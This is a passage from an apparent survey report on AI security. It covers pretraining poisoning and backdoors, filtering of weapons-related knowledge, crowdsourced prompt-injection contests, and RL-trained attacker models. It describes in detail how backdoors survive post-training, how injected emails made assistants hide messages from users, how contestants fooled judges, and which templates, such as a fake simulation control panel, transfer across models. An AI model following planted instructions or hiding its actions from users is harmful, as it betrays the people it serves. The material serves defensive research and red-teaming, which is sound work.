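| 12 billion (600M model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 40 billion (2B model) | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 140 billion (7B model) | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
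| 260 billion (13B model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 10 trillion (hypothetical) | 0.000004% | 6 million |

If success depended on the share, the attacker would need about 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest, and a developer could dilute the poison by adding clean text. The experiments show no such protection. A larger corpus even helps the attacker, who has more places to plant the same 250 documents. (The last row of the table is an extrapolation, to a corpus almost 40 times larger than any in the study.)

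The larger models also had more clean data, so dilution may weaken the attack while larger models learn more from each example, and the two effects may cancel. To test the effect of clean data alone, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual number of tokens, and the attack worked about equally well. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with poisoned examples that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate. This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts what the model has learned about the trigger.

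Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues warn that more complex ones may need more poisoned documents. They also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and in their limited tests it did not survive.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command. In the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, the attack worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion, although all three models had trained on the same amount of poisoned data. A second kind of trigger was much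 less effective, at 10.5% in the largest agent.

So a backdoor can survive post-training. But 0.1% of this corpus is 100 million tokens, over 200 times the amount Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model, but the 92.7% figure doesn't apply to an attacker with only a few hundred documents.

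### Finding and removing the poison

Ordinary testing does not help detect poisoned models. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks, and they ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples when the prompt did not contain the trigger.

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data. In the largest agent, the attack success rate per prompt was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after each of three stages of clean post-training, so the later stages removed essentially nothing. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, but the backdoor did not disappear. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

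Developers can also try to find the poisoned documents before training. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests six such defences and reports that poisoning can survive them. In some of the tests, the defender knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets. One of the six defences flags samples with unusual word frequencies, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean samples. At that rate, a developer screening a corpus of 410 million documents would throw away about 20 million harmless ones to find perhaps 250 poisoned ones.

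Even a good filter may only make an attack harder. If it catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 2,500 instead of 250, or write them so that the filter misses more.

Another approach is to examine the trained model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests models that summarise text by checking whether small edits to the opening sentences damage the summaries more than they should. The test doesn't need the training data, but it works only if the poison has taught the model to depend on the position of sentences. Souly and colleagues call for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned samples, and later results suggest that developers still need them.

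### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Dangerous knowledge is easier to filter than poisoned data in one respect, because the people who wrote about it weren't trying to evade a filter. The main reason to remove it before training is that removing it afterwards works badly. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. As a stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, they used a set of related but fairly harmless facts that experts had selected. Their pipeline had two stages:

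1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, stayed in without further checks.
2. A small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the rest. The pipeline removed those above a threshold.

Building and running the filter took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the main corpus. The developers could also use different versions of the filter for the main corpus and for the final phase of pretraining, which has more scientific text.

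| Filtering | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, choices hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist alone throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist alone, then both stages in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Guessing gives 25% on all three tests. The filtered models do little better than that when the choices are hidden. They do better on multiple choice, possibly because they can rule out unlikely answers without knowing the subject. Filtering lowers general knowledge scores by only 0.1 to 1.7 points, but these models were weak to begin with, and a stronger one might lose more.

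### Resistance to fine-tuning, and text in the prompt

To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on papers about the removed subject for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore knowledge that the filter had kept out.

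The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can do that can probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than computing time, since the experts' question set and its accompanying papers cost over $200,000 to produce. They leave open how much data an attacker would need.

Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions and, with each one, gave the models a paper abstract containing the answer. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology they had never learned. An attacker who has the right papers, or an agent with a search tool, can supply the missing facts. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text in this way, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned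 the model and supplied the text. O'Brien has separately warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models when it is insufficient on its own.

The method also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing unwanted behaviour. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a few documents, but don't need precise knowledge to be rude or obey a harmful request.

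### Anthropic's results and later experiments

Anthropic tested whether filtering pretraining data could reduce its own models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model scored 2.9 points lower. The effect is modest, and even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject. They did not test whether fine-tuning could reverse the effect.

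Chen and colleagues' comparison of filters is more informative. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they added it as a second step after one that needed less. Harmful knowledge went up slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as the unwanted subject. If a harmless page contains a few medical sentences, the model can still learn from the rest. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the compute to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about one thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents removed. Both effects grew with model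 size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences, where knowledge of viral proteins was harder to restore in larger models.

These trends look encouraging for larger models, but O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. Both could be right, because the experiments measure what a model fails to learn, while a more capable model may also be better at using whatever an attacker puts in the prompt.

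Filtering may not be the most durable option either. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added training steps that suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as with filtering alone to match the unfiltered model's performance on medical text. But Anthropic, which is developing an alternative to filtering called GRAM, cautions that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

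### Judging whether a developer screened well

Developers seldom publish enough detail for others to judge their screening. Fortune (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, calling AI companies "incredibly secretive" about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Such a list shows what a developer tried to remove, but readers also need error rates and tests of the trained model to judge how well the screening worked.

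The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that a filter removes, and it depends heavily on which documents are screened. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in one test set, but the reported figures imply that it also flagged about 69% of the harmless ones. That set consisted mostly of biology papers and web pages the blocklist had already flagged. In the full corpus, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of all documents, so the false-positive rate there cannot be much above 8%. The rate on harmless documents about closely related subjects is more useful, because a model is most likely to lose useful knowledge when those are removed.

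A second filter can help show how much harmless text the first one removes. When O'Brien and colleagues removed only documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, the share of the corpus removed fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, about nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed were harmless.

Held-out probes are questions that played no part in building the filter. They should cover both the removed subject and harmless related subjects, such as general biology. In *Deep Ignorance* the test questions were not fully held out, because the blocklist came from a collection that included papers on which some of the questions were based. The filter may therefore look better on this test than it would on other dangerous knowledge. Probes are of little use for detecting poisoning unless the tester can guess the trigger.

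A fine-tuning test should measure how many tokens it takes to bring a filtered model up to the unfiltered model's score, as Glarou and Jaggi do. Reporting that a model "resisted" some number of steps is less informative, because an attacker with better data or settings might have succeeded sooner. The test should also include runs in which the attacker supplies the missing facts in the prompt, because this defeated the filter in *Deep Ignorance* without any fine-tuning.

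## Collecting attacks from people

Developers who want to train a language model to resist attacks can get a large set of them by paying the public to write them. An organiser puts models online, tells participants what to make them do, and rewards those who succeed. In two forerunners from 2023, HackAPrompt participants tried to make a model drop its task and print a set phrase, and players of the online game Tensor Trust wrote defences and attacked each other's. Organisers have since moved on to agents, which can do more damage than models that only produce text.

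### Three collections

Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, ran the largest contest in March and April 2025 on its website, the Arena. Participants could attack an agent as its user or plant text in material the agent read. The results are in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which Gray Swan wrote with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

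In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (IPI Arena), participants could attack AI agents only through text planted in content the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results.

LLMail-Inject simulated an email assistant protected by defences that participants knew about. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere ran it in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the data.

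| | Agent competition | IPI Arena | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 | 839 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 | 2 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 | 4, in 64 combinations with models and defences |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 | 461,640 |
| Successes | about 62,000 | 8,648 | about 3,000 different prompts |
| Curated benchmark | 4,700 attacks | 2,679 attacks | several subsets |
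| Open to the public | no attacks | 95 attacks | everything |

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each of the Gray Swan contests, and fewer than 1% did in the main phase of LLMail-Inject. An attack in LLMail-Inject usually had to get past a separate defence as well as the model, so the lower rate isn't evidence that its models were stronger.

### Scenarios and access

Organisers write each scenario in advance, along with a test of whether an attack succeeded. In one IPI Arena scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Dziemian and colleagues chose target actions like these because they resemble the assistant's own work.

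The attack also had to stay hidden, since users tend to see only an agent's final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its reported ASR was 8.5% per attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's reported rate was 0.5%, but would have been about 2% without the concealment requirement.

Organisers must also decide how much to tell the attackers. In the IPI Arena, attackers saw the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to make the model take. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also asked providers to switch off their filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The results therefore describe the models on their own, which makes them more useful for training a model than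 for judging a finished product.

Participants in LLMail-Inject could read how each defence worked, but they never saw the assistant's reply or the exact name of its email tool. After each try they learned whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether the defence had caught it, and whether the assistant had called the tool with the right recipient and text. They could therefore adapt their attacks both to the defence's design and to the results of earlier tries.

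Gray Swan hid the models' names in both of its contests. In the IPI Arena, it also gave each participant a different set of false names, so the default choice of model was effectively random. Most models in that contest had between 130 and 160 attackers each, so it is less likely that some looked robust because few people had tried them.

### What the prizes reward

Participants write the kinds of attack that win prizes. The agent competition offered $171,800 in prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a model. Rewarding the number of successes favours people who find one template that works and reuse it everywhere. Rewarding the first success favours known tricks over original ones that take longer to develop. A prize for the shortest attack would fill the dataset with blunt commands, unlike the emails a patient attacker would write.

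LLMail-Inject used a formula to push participants towards harder targets. A team that solved one combination of scenario, model and defence received

$$\max(0.75,\;0.95^{r})\times 0.85^{s}$$

where $r$ is the number of teams that solved it earlier and $s$ is the number that solved it in total. If ten teams solve a combination, the first receives 0.20 points and the last 0.15. A team that is alone in solving one receives 0.85. Difficulty therefore counts for much more than speed. But each team scores only once per combination, so it has no reason to look for a second, different way in.

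Successful attacks are cheap to collect. Not counting staff and computing costs, prize money came to about $2.80 per success in the agent competition and $4.60 in the IPI Arena, which had a $40,000 pool. These are averages across models, and a strong model can be much harder to attack, as with Claude Opus 4.5, where 12,000 attempts produced only about 60 successes. The 50 most active participants in the IPI Arena accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the data reflects the habits of a small group.

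### Judging and false successes

In the agent competition, three language models decided by majority vote whether an attack had achieved a goal that a program can't easily check, such as speaking a forbidden language. Participants whose attacks failed could appeal to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK AI Security Institute.

Some participants fooled the judges instead of the agent. One scenario forbade the agent to speak French, and a participant asked it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. In another, an attack counted only if the agent overcharged for insulin knowing that this was wrong, but a participant persuaded it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, which made the price fair. Others supplied the forbidden content in encoded form and had the agent produce it. Appeals can't remove such entries, because participants don't appeal when the judges rule in their favor.

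If a developer trains a model on attacks wrongly judged successful, the model learns to resist harmless requests. Gray Swan therefore applied a stricter judge to the attacks from the agent competition before building its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from them. It then took up to five attacks for each pair of model and scenario, for a total of 4,700.

Most IPI Arena scenarios used two tests. A program checked the agent's action, and a language model scored its reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. A score above 7 counted as a pass. The language model did not see the planted text, which should make it harder for an attack to influence its score. The organisers based the threshold on their experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

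An attack in LLMail-Inject succeeded only if it triggered an exact tool call, which is hard to fake. The raw data still needed cleaning, because people also sent ordinary emails to see how the defences would react. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to label the prompts from the main phase that had not triggered the tool. It classed about 9,500 as harmless and could not classify another 24,000. A developer who used every submission as an example of an attack would therefore train partly on ordinary emails.

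### Duplicates and balance

For each model and scenario in the IPI Arena, the organisers removed exact duplicates, but near-copies that differed by as little as a comma remained. The largest group of near-copies had 63 attacks, all from one participant. A limit of nine attacks per model and scenario kept such groups from dominating the benchmark, but there were still few attacks on models that people had rarely broken. Over half of the 2,679 attacks were against five of the more vulnerable models, and 44 were against Claude Opus 4.5.

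To limit repetition, LLMail-Inject's second phase blocked successful attacks from the first and close paraphrases of them, so participants had to write something different. Abdelnabi and colleagues advise splitting the data into training and test sets by team and phase. A random split would put a team's small revisions of one email in both sets, and a model could pass the test by recognising them.

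### How long the models held out

Every model in the agent competition failed in every scenario. On the ART benchmark, one attack per scenario broke models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks broke most models in nearly all of them. Gray Swan selected attacks that had already worked on some model, so these figures measure how many attempts someone who already has good attacks needs, not how long it takes to find one.

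LLMail-Inject reveals more about how people search for a working attack. Teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 tries before first beating a text classifier, and 506 before first beating a separate language model that read the emails and flagged injections. The number of tries varied enormously between teams for both defences. In the second phase, no team got past all the defences combined when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. However, the combined defences also wrongly flagged 10% of a sample of 1,000 real office emails.

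Robustness varied widely between models in the IPI Arena. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of attacks.

Size and general ability explained little of the difference in robustness between models. In the agent competition, a model's release date had almost no relation to its robustness, and GPT-4.5 was not much more robust than GPT-4o despite being about ten times larger. In the IPI Arena, the correlation between ASR and scores on a hard science test was weak and could have been due to chance. Within the Claude family, however, more capable models had lower ASRs, with 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude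 that a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

Newer models have done better on the same kind of test. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro because 344 of the attacks were collected on it, but its rate would be at least 37% without them. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives second-hand figures for a later set of 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time on Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so developers still differ widely.

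### Attacks that work on many models

The replays also showed that an attack's success rate on other models depends on which model it first broke. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. The same pattern had appeared in the agent competition a year earlier.

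Two features of the contest affect these numbers. Participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to others, which makes transfer look more common than it would be among independent attackers. Most attacks ran only once on each model, and many failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had broken.

A few templates worked across many scenarios and models. The family of 63 near-copies told the agent that it was inside a simulation and offered a fake control panel. Together, they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Other common classes imitate the model's own reasoning or the markers that separate a user's message from the rest of the text. The classes that worked best against coding agents mostly differed from those that worked best against agents with other tools, so a developer can't assume that a set collected for one kind of agent will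 cover another.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested their collection on models that had not been in the contest. The attacks triggered the email tool 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The rate was 32% on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with less than 5% on older benchmarks built from a few templates. Participants had written the attacks for two small models, so these results seem to conflict with the finding that attacks on weak models transfer poorly. But the replay was an easier test, because the attacks did not have to evade a defence or be concealed, and GPT-4o was not especially robust.

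### Publishing or withholding the attacks

LLMail-Inject released every submission, the scenarios, and all the defences except one commercial classifier, for which it released only the outputs. Anyone, including an attacker, can check the labels, train a filter on the prompts, adapt them to a different task or generate new attacks from them. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model rewrite the attacks to make an agent delete calendar entries, 45% succeeded on GPT-4o. They also generated 500 new attacks from a list of techniques found in the data, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

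Public data also loses value as a test. Developers may train on it deliberately, or by accident when they scrape the web, and a later model may then score well because it was trained on the test data. None of the three papers measures how often this happens. Gray Swan said it planned a private leaderboard for ART to prevent overfitting and misuse, and Abdelnabi and colleagues note that ART's attacks remain unreleased. Outsiders therefore can't look for false successes or repeat the analysis. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the data. According to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, it uses attacks from the Arena to train an attacker model and a filter that it sells.

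As a compromise, the IPI Arena gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the British and American government institutes all the attacks. It gave the public 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL but no closed model. This is cautious, but it leaves independent researchers with the attacks least likely to be informative about the strongest models.

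Attacks go out of date even when they are kept secret. Google DeepMind's results with competition attacks on recent Gemini models suggest that a collection regularly needs new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues intend to hold new rounds every quarter.

### The Arena after October 2026

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena for agents on 20 October 2026. It opened with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. New scenarios were due each week until 2 November.

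Models on the public site now run with their guardrails on. Successful attacks there should be better evidence about deployed products than those from the IPI Arena, but it will be harder to tell whether the model or its filter failed. Gray Swan also runs private arenas, sometimes without guardrails, for vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. The company attacks the test environments itself before a contest and monitors the agents during it, because an agent might escape. The rules require a human to direct every agent, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is banned.

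The relaunch also responds to a shortage of skilled people. When the Arena opened in 2024, the best attacker was a lawyer from Melbourne, and attackers usually broke even the strongest chatbots within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The new site offers exercises for beginners, training certificates and a route into paid testing. Membership figures are a poor guide to how many people can do this work, since Gray Swan (2026) claimed more than 23,000 red-teamers in December, but 50 people did most of the work in the IPI Arena.

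Automated attackers may ease the shortage. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's attacker model succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a trial on a replica of the IPI Arena. People succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

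## Generating attacks with trained attacker models

Contests take weeks to run, and a developer needs fresh attacks whenever the defender model changes. An attacker model, a language model that writes attacks on another model, can supply them much faster. Developers use attacker models in two main ways. In prompted search, the attacker model's weights stay fixed, and it revises each attack until one works. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the weights so that the model writes successful attacks more often.

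### Prompted search

PAIR and TAP, two search methods from 2023, began as jailbreak tools, and researchers later adapted them to prompt injection. In PAIR, the attacker model proposes an attack, a judge scores the target's response, and the attacker model uses the result to improve the attack. TAP generates several revisions at each step, drops the least promising and continues from the rest.

Neither method carries anything over from one scenario to the next, so the thousandth scenario takes as much work as the first. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 1,700 scenarios from 13 benchmarks against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small version of the Meta model trained to resist prompt injection. PAIR made about 44 queries per scenario and had an average success rate of 16%, while TAP made 48 and reached 11%. A third method, which draws on a library of known strategies, reached 21%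 with 114 queries. That third method succeeded 99% of the time against a different model with no defence, so search can be adequate for a weak target.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning takes more work at the start, but the attacker model can then write attacks for new scenarios without a fresh search. A developer building a training set for the email assistant might proceed as follows:

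1. Choose a scenario, such as the attempt to steal a password-reset code from the inbox.
2. Have the attacker model write a group of candidate emails for it, say eight.
3. Run the assistant on each candidate separately, in a test environment with no real mail.
4. Have the judge give a reward of 1 if the code left the mailbox and 0 if it did not.
5. Compare each reward with the group's average, and update the attacker model so that the better candidates become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
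6. Store the successes, with their scenarios, for training the assistant.

Most of the researchers discussed below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for the fifth step. It gives each candidate an advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages it:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the candidate's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one email in a group of eight works, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The successful email gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331=2.65$, and each failure gets $-0.125/0.331=-0.38$. The update therefore pushes the attacker strongly towards the successful email and slightly away from each of the seven failures.

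If all eight emails fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (A tiny constant added to $\sigma_r$ prevents division by zero.) The developer has run the assistant eight times, but the attacker model has learned nothing about which email was better.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attack succeeds with probability $s$, a group of $K$ attacks is informative with probability

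$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

A group of eight attacks has a 57% chance of including at least one success when one attack in ten works, 8% when one in a hundred works, and 0.8% when one in a thousand works. Training therefore slows down badly against models that are hard to attack, which are the ones a developer most wants to test.

### Learning from rare successes

One remedy is to add an easier target. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains the attacker model against an undefended model and a defended one at the same time. The attacker can learn from its successes against the undefended model while the defended one still blocks nearly everything. When Yin, Geng and colleagues compared RL-Hammer with their own method, it succeeded in 48% of attempts on Meta-SecAlign-8B, compared with 5% for plain GRPO. But it succeeded in only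 1% of attempts on one benchmark, where the user wanted only a short answer drawn from long documents. Yin, Geng and colleagues suspect that attacks that work on an undefended model are sometimes a poor guide to what works on a defended one.

Another remedy is to change the reward. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramer, 2026) replaces the success-or-failure signal with a learned score that compares candidate attacks, so two failed attacks can receive different rewards. The paper reports an attack success rate of 21.88% on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, on which template attacks failed completely.

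PISmith keeps the plain reward and a single target but changes the update. Yin, Geng and colleagues identified two problems with plain GRPO. First, the attacker model settles on the first few attacks that work and soon writes nearly identical text, so it stops finding new ones. Second, when successes are rare, the many failures dominate the update. To address the first problem, PISmith adds a bonus for varied output only when variety has fallen below a threshold, and the bonus grows as successes become rarer. To address the second, it multiplies the advantage of successful attacks by up to five. In the group of eight emails, the multiplier would be four, which would raise the success's advantage from 2.65 to 10.6 and leave the failures at $-0.38$.

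Each change helps more when combined with the other. Averaged over the 13 benchmarks, ASR per attempt on Meta-SecAlign-8B was 5% with neither change, 9% with only the heavier weighting, 57% with only the variety bonus, and 87% with both. The attacker model had just 4 billion parameters and had trained on 100 examples from a single question-answering task. Adding 200 examples from two other tasks raised ASR to 99%, which suggests that the range of training scenarios matters as well as the algorithm.

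But a multiplier has no effect when every attack fails. PISmith and RL-Hammer both had an ASR of zero against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, two OpenAI models from 2026. Yin, Jin and colleagues solved this with a curriculum, training one attacker model against a series of increasingly robust targets. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection scenarios in which agents work with code repositories, shops and everyday services. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attacks worked.

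| Targets during training, in order | ASR on Luna | ASR on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Final target only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The results depended mostly on the choice of intermediate targets. GPT-4o-mini was too weak to be a useful first target, because the attacker model trained against it learned to order the agent to abandon the user's task, which stronger models reject. Later attacker models instead presented an extra action as part of the user's task.

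The team suggests freezing the attacker model before each stage and checking whether it ever succeeds against the next target. An attacker trained only against GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After training against Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough for the next stage to work.

The 45% figure is somewhat inflated because the benchmark includes the repository scenarios used in training. On the shopping scenarios, which the attacker model had not seen, the figure was 31.7%. But the attacker model also worked on six models it had never trained against, breaking 22% to 95% of scenarios in ten tries.

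### Rewarding variety

An attacker model rewarded only for success gains nothing by finding a second method once one works, so it tends to repeat a few successful attacks. Researchers call this mode collapse. A defender trained on the resulting dataset may get thousands of examples that use only a handful of methods.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to prevent this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first had a language model produce thousands of attacker goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. They then trained an attacker model to make several attempts at each goal, rewarding it for attempts that differed from its earlier ones.

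To measure the difference, they turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They removed the part that reflected the goal, leaving mostly style. The diversity reward was one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. They multiplied it by the success reward, so an original attack that failed earned little.

For jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, the results were:

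| Method | ASR per attempt | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Training with a success reward only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.48 |

The full method recovered much of the lost variety, but an attack counted as successful if a moderation filter flagged the answer. The multi-step attacker models had mostly learned to set off the filter, and they succeeded only about 3% of the time when the judge scored whether the answer met the specific goal.

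Rewards based on wording are also easy to earn in unhelpful ways. The attacker models learned to pad their attacks with arbitrary text, so the team had to add a length penalty. Another method the team tested scored fairly high on diversity, but its attacks looked much alike to a human reader. Embeddings can differ when two attacks use the same trick with different vocabulary.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, had mixed results with a similar reward. Their attacker model, built at NVIDIA, takes any goal described in ordinary language. A larger model supplies specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for the judge. Training raised the average ASR from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds. (A different test of success applied to the new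 goals, so the two gains are not strictly comparable.)

They then added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set generated by the untrained model. In one run, the attacks became more varied and worked better on new goals but slightly worse on familiar ones. In another run, which used the settings that had previously worked best, training collapsed and the attacker model almost never succeeded.

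Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse, and they ran each setting only once. One possible cause is that they added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, so an attack could earn the diversity reward without succeeding. The strength of this incentive is hard to judge because the paper gives the reward for success as 1.0 in one place and 0.2 in another. A developer who tries a diversity reward should at least track the success rate separately from the total reward, or a collapse could go unnoticed.

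### Choosing a method, a target and a judge

The PISmith experiments allow a rough comparison of cost. Dividing each method's total queries by the number of scenarios it broke on Meta-SecAlign-8B gives:

| Method | Total queries | Scenarios broken, of 1,700 | Queries per scenario broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 32,000 | 1,700 | 19 |
| RL-Hammer | 47,000 | 1,290 | 37 |
| Plain GRPO | 32,000 | 250 | 130 |
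| PAIR | 74,460 | 330 | 220 |
| TAP | 82,110 | 225 | 360 |
| Strategy library | 194,140 | 385 | 510 |

Training an attacker model takes fewer queries than search only when there are enough scenarios. PISmith made 15,000 queries before its first test and then ten per scenario, so PAIR, a search method, makes fewer queries in total for up to about 440 scenarios. Search makes sense for a quick check of a weakly defended product, and training makes sense for building a large set of attacks against a strongly defended one.

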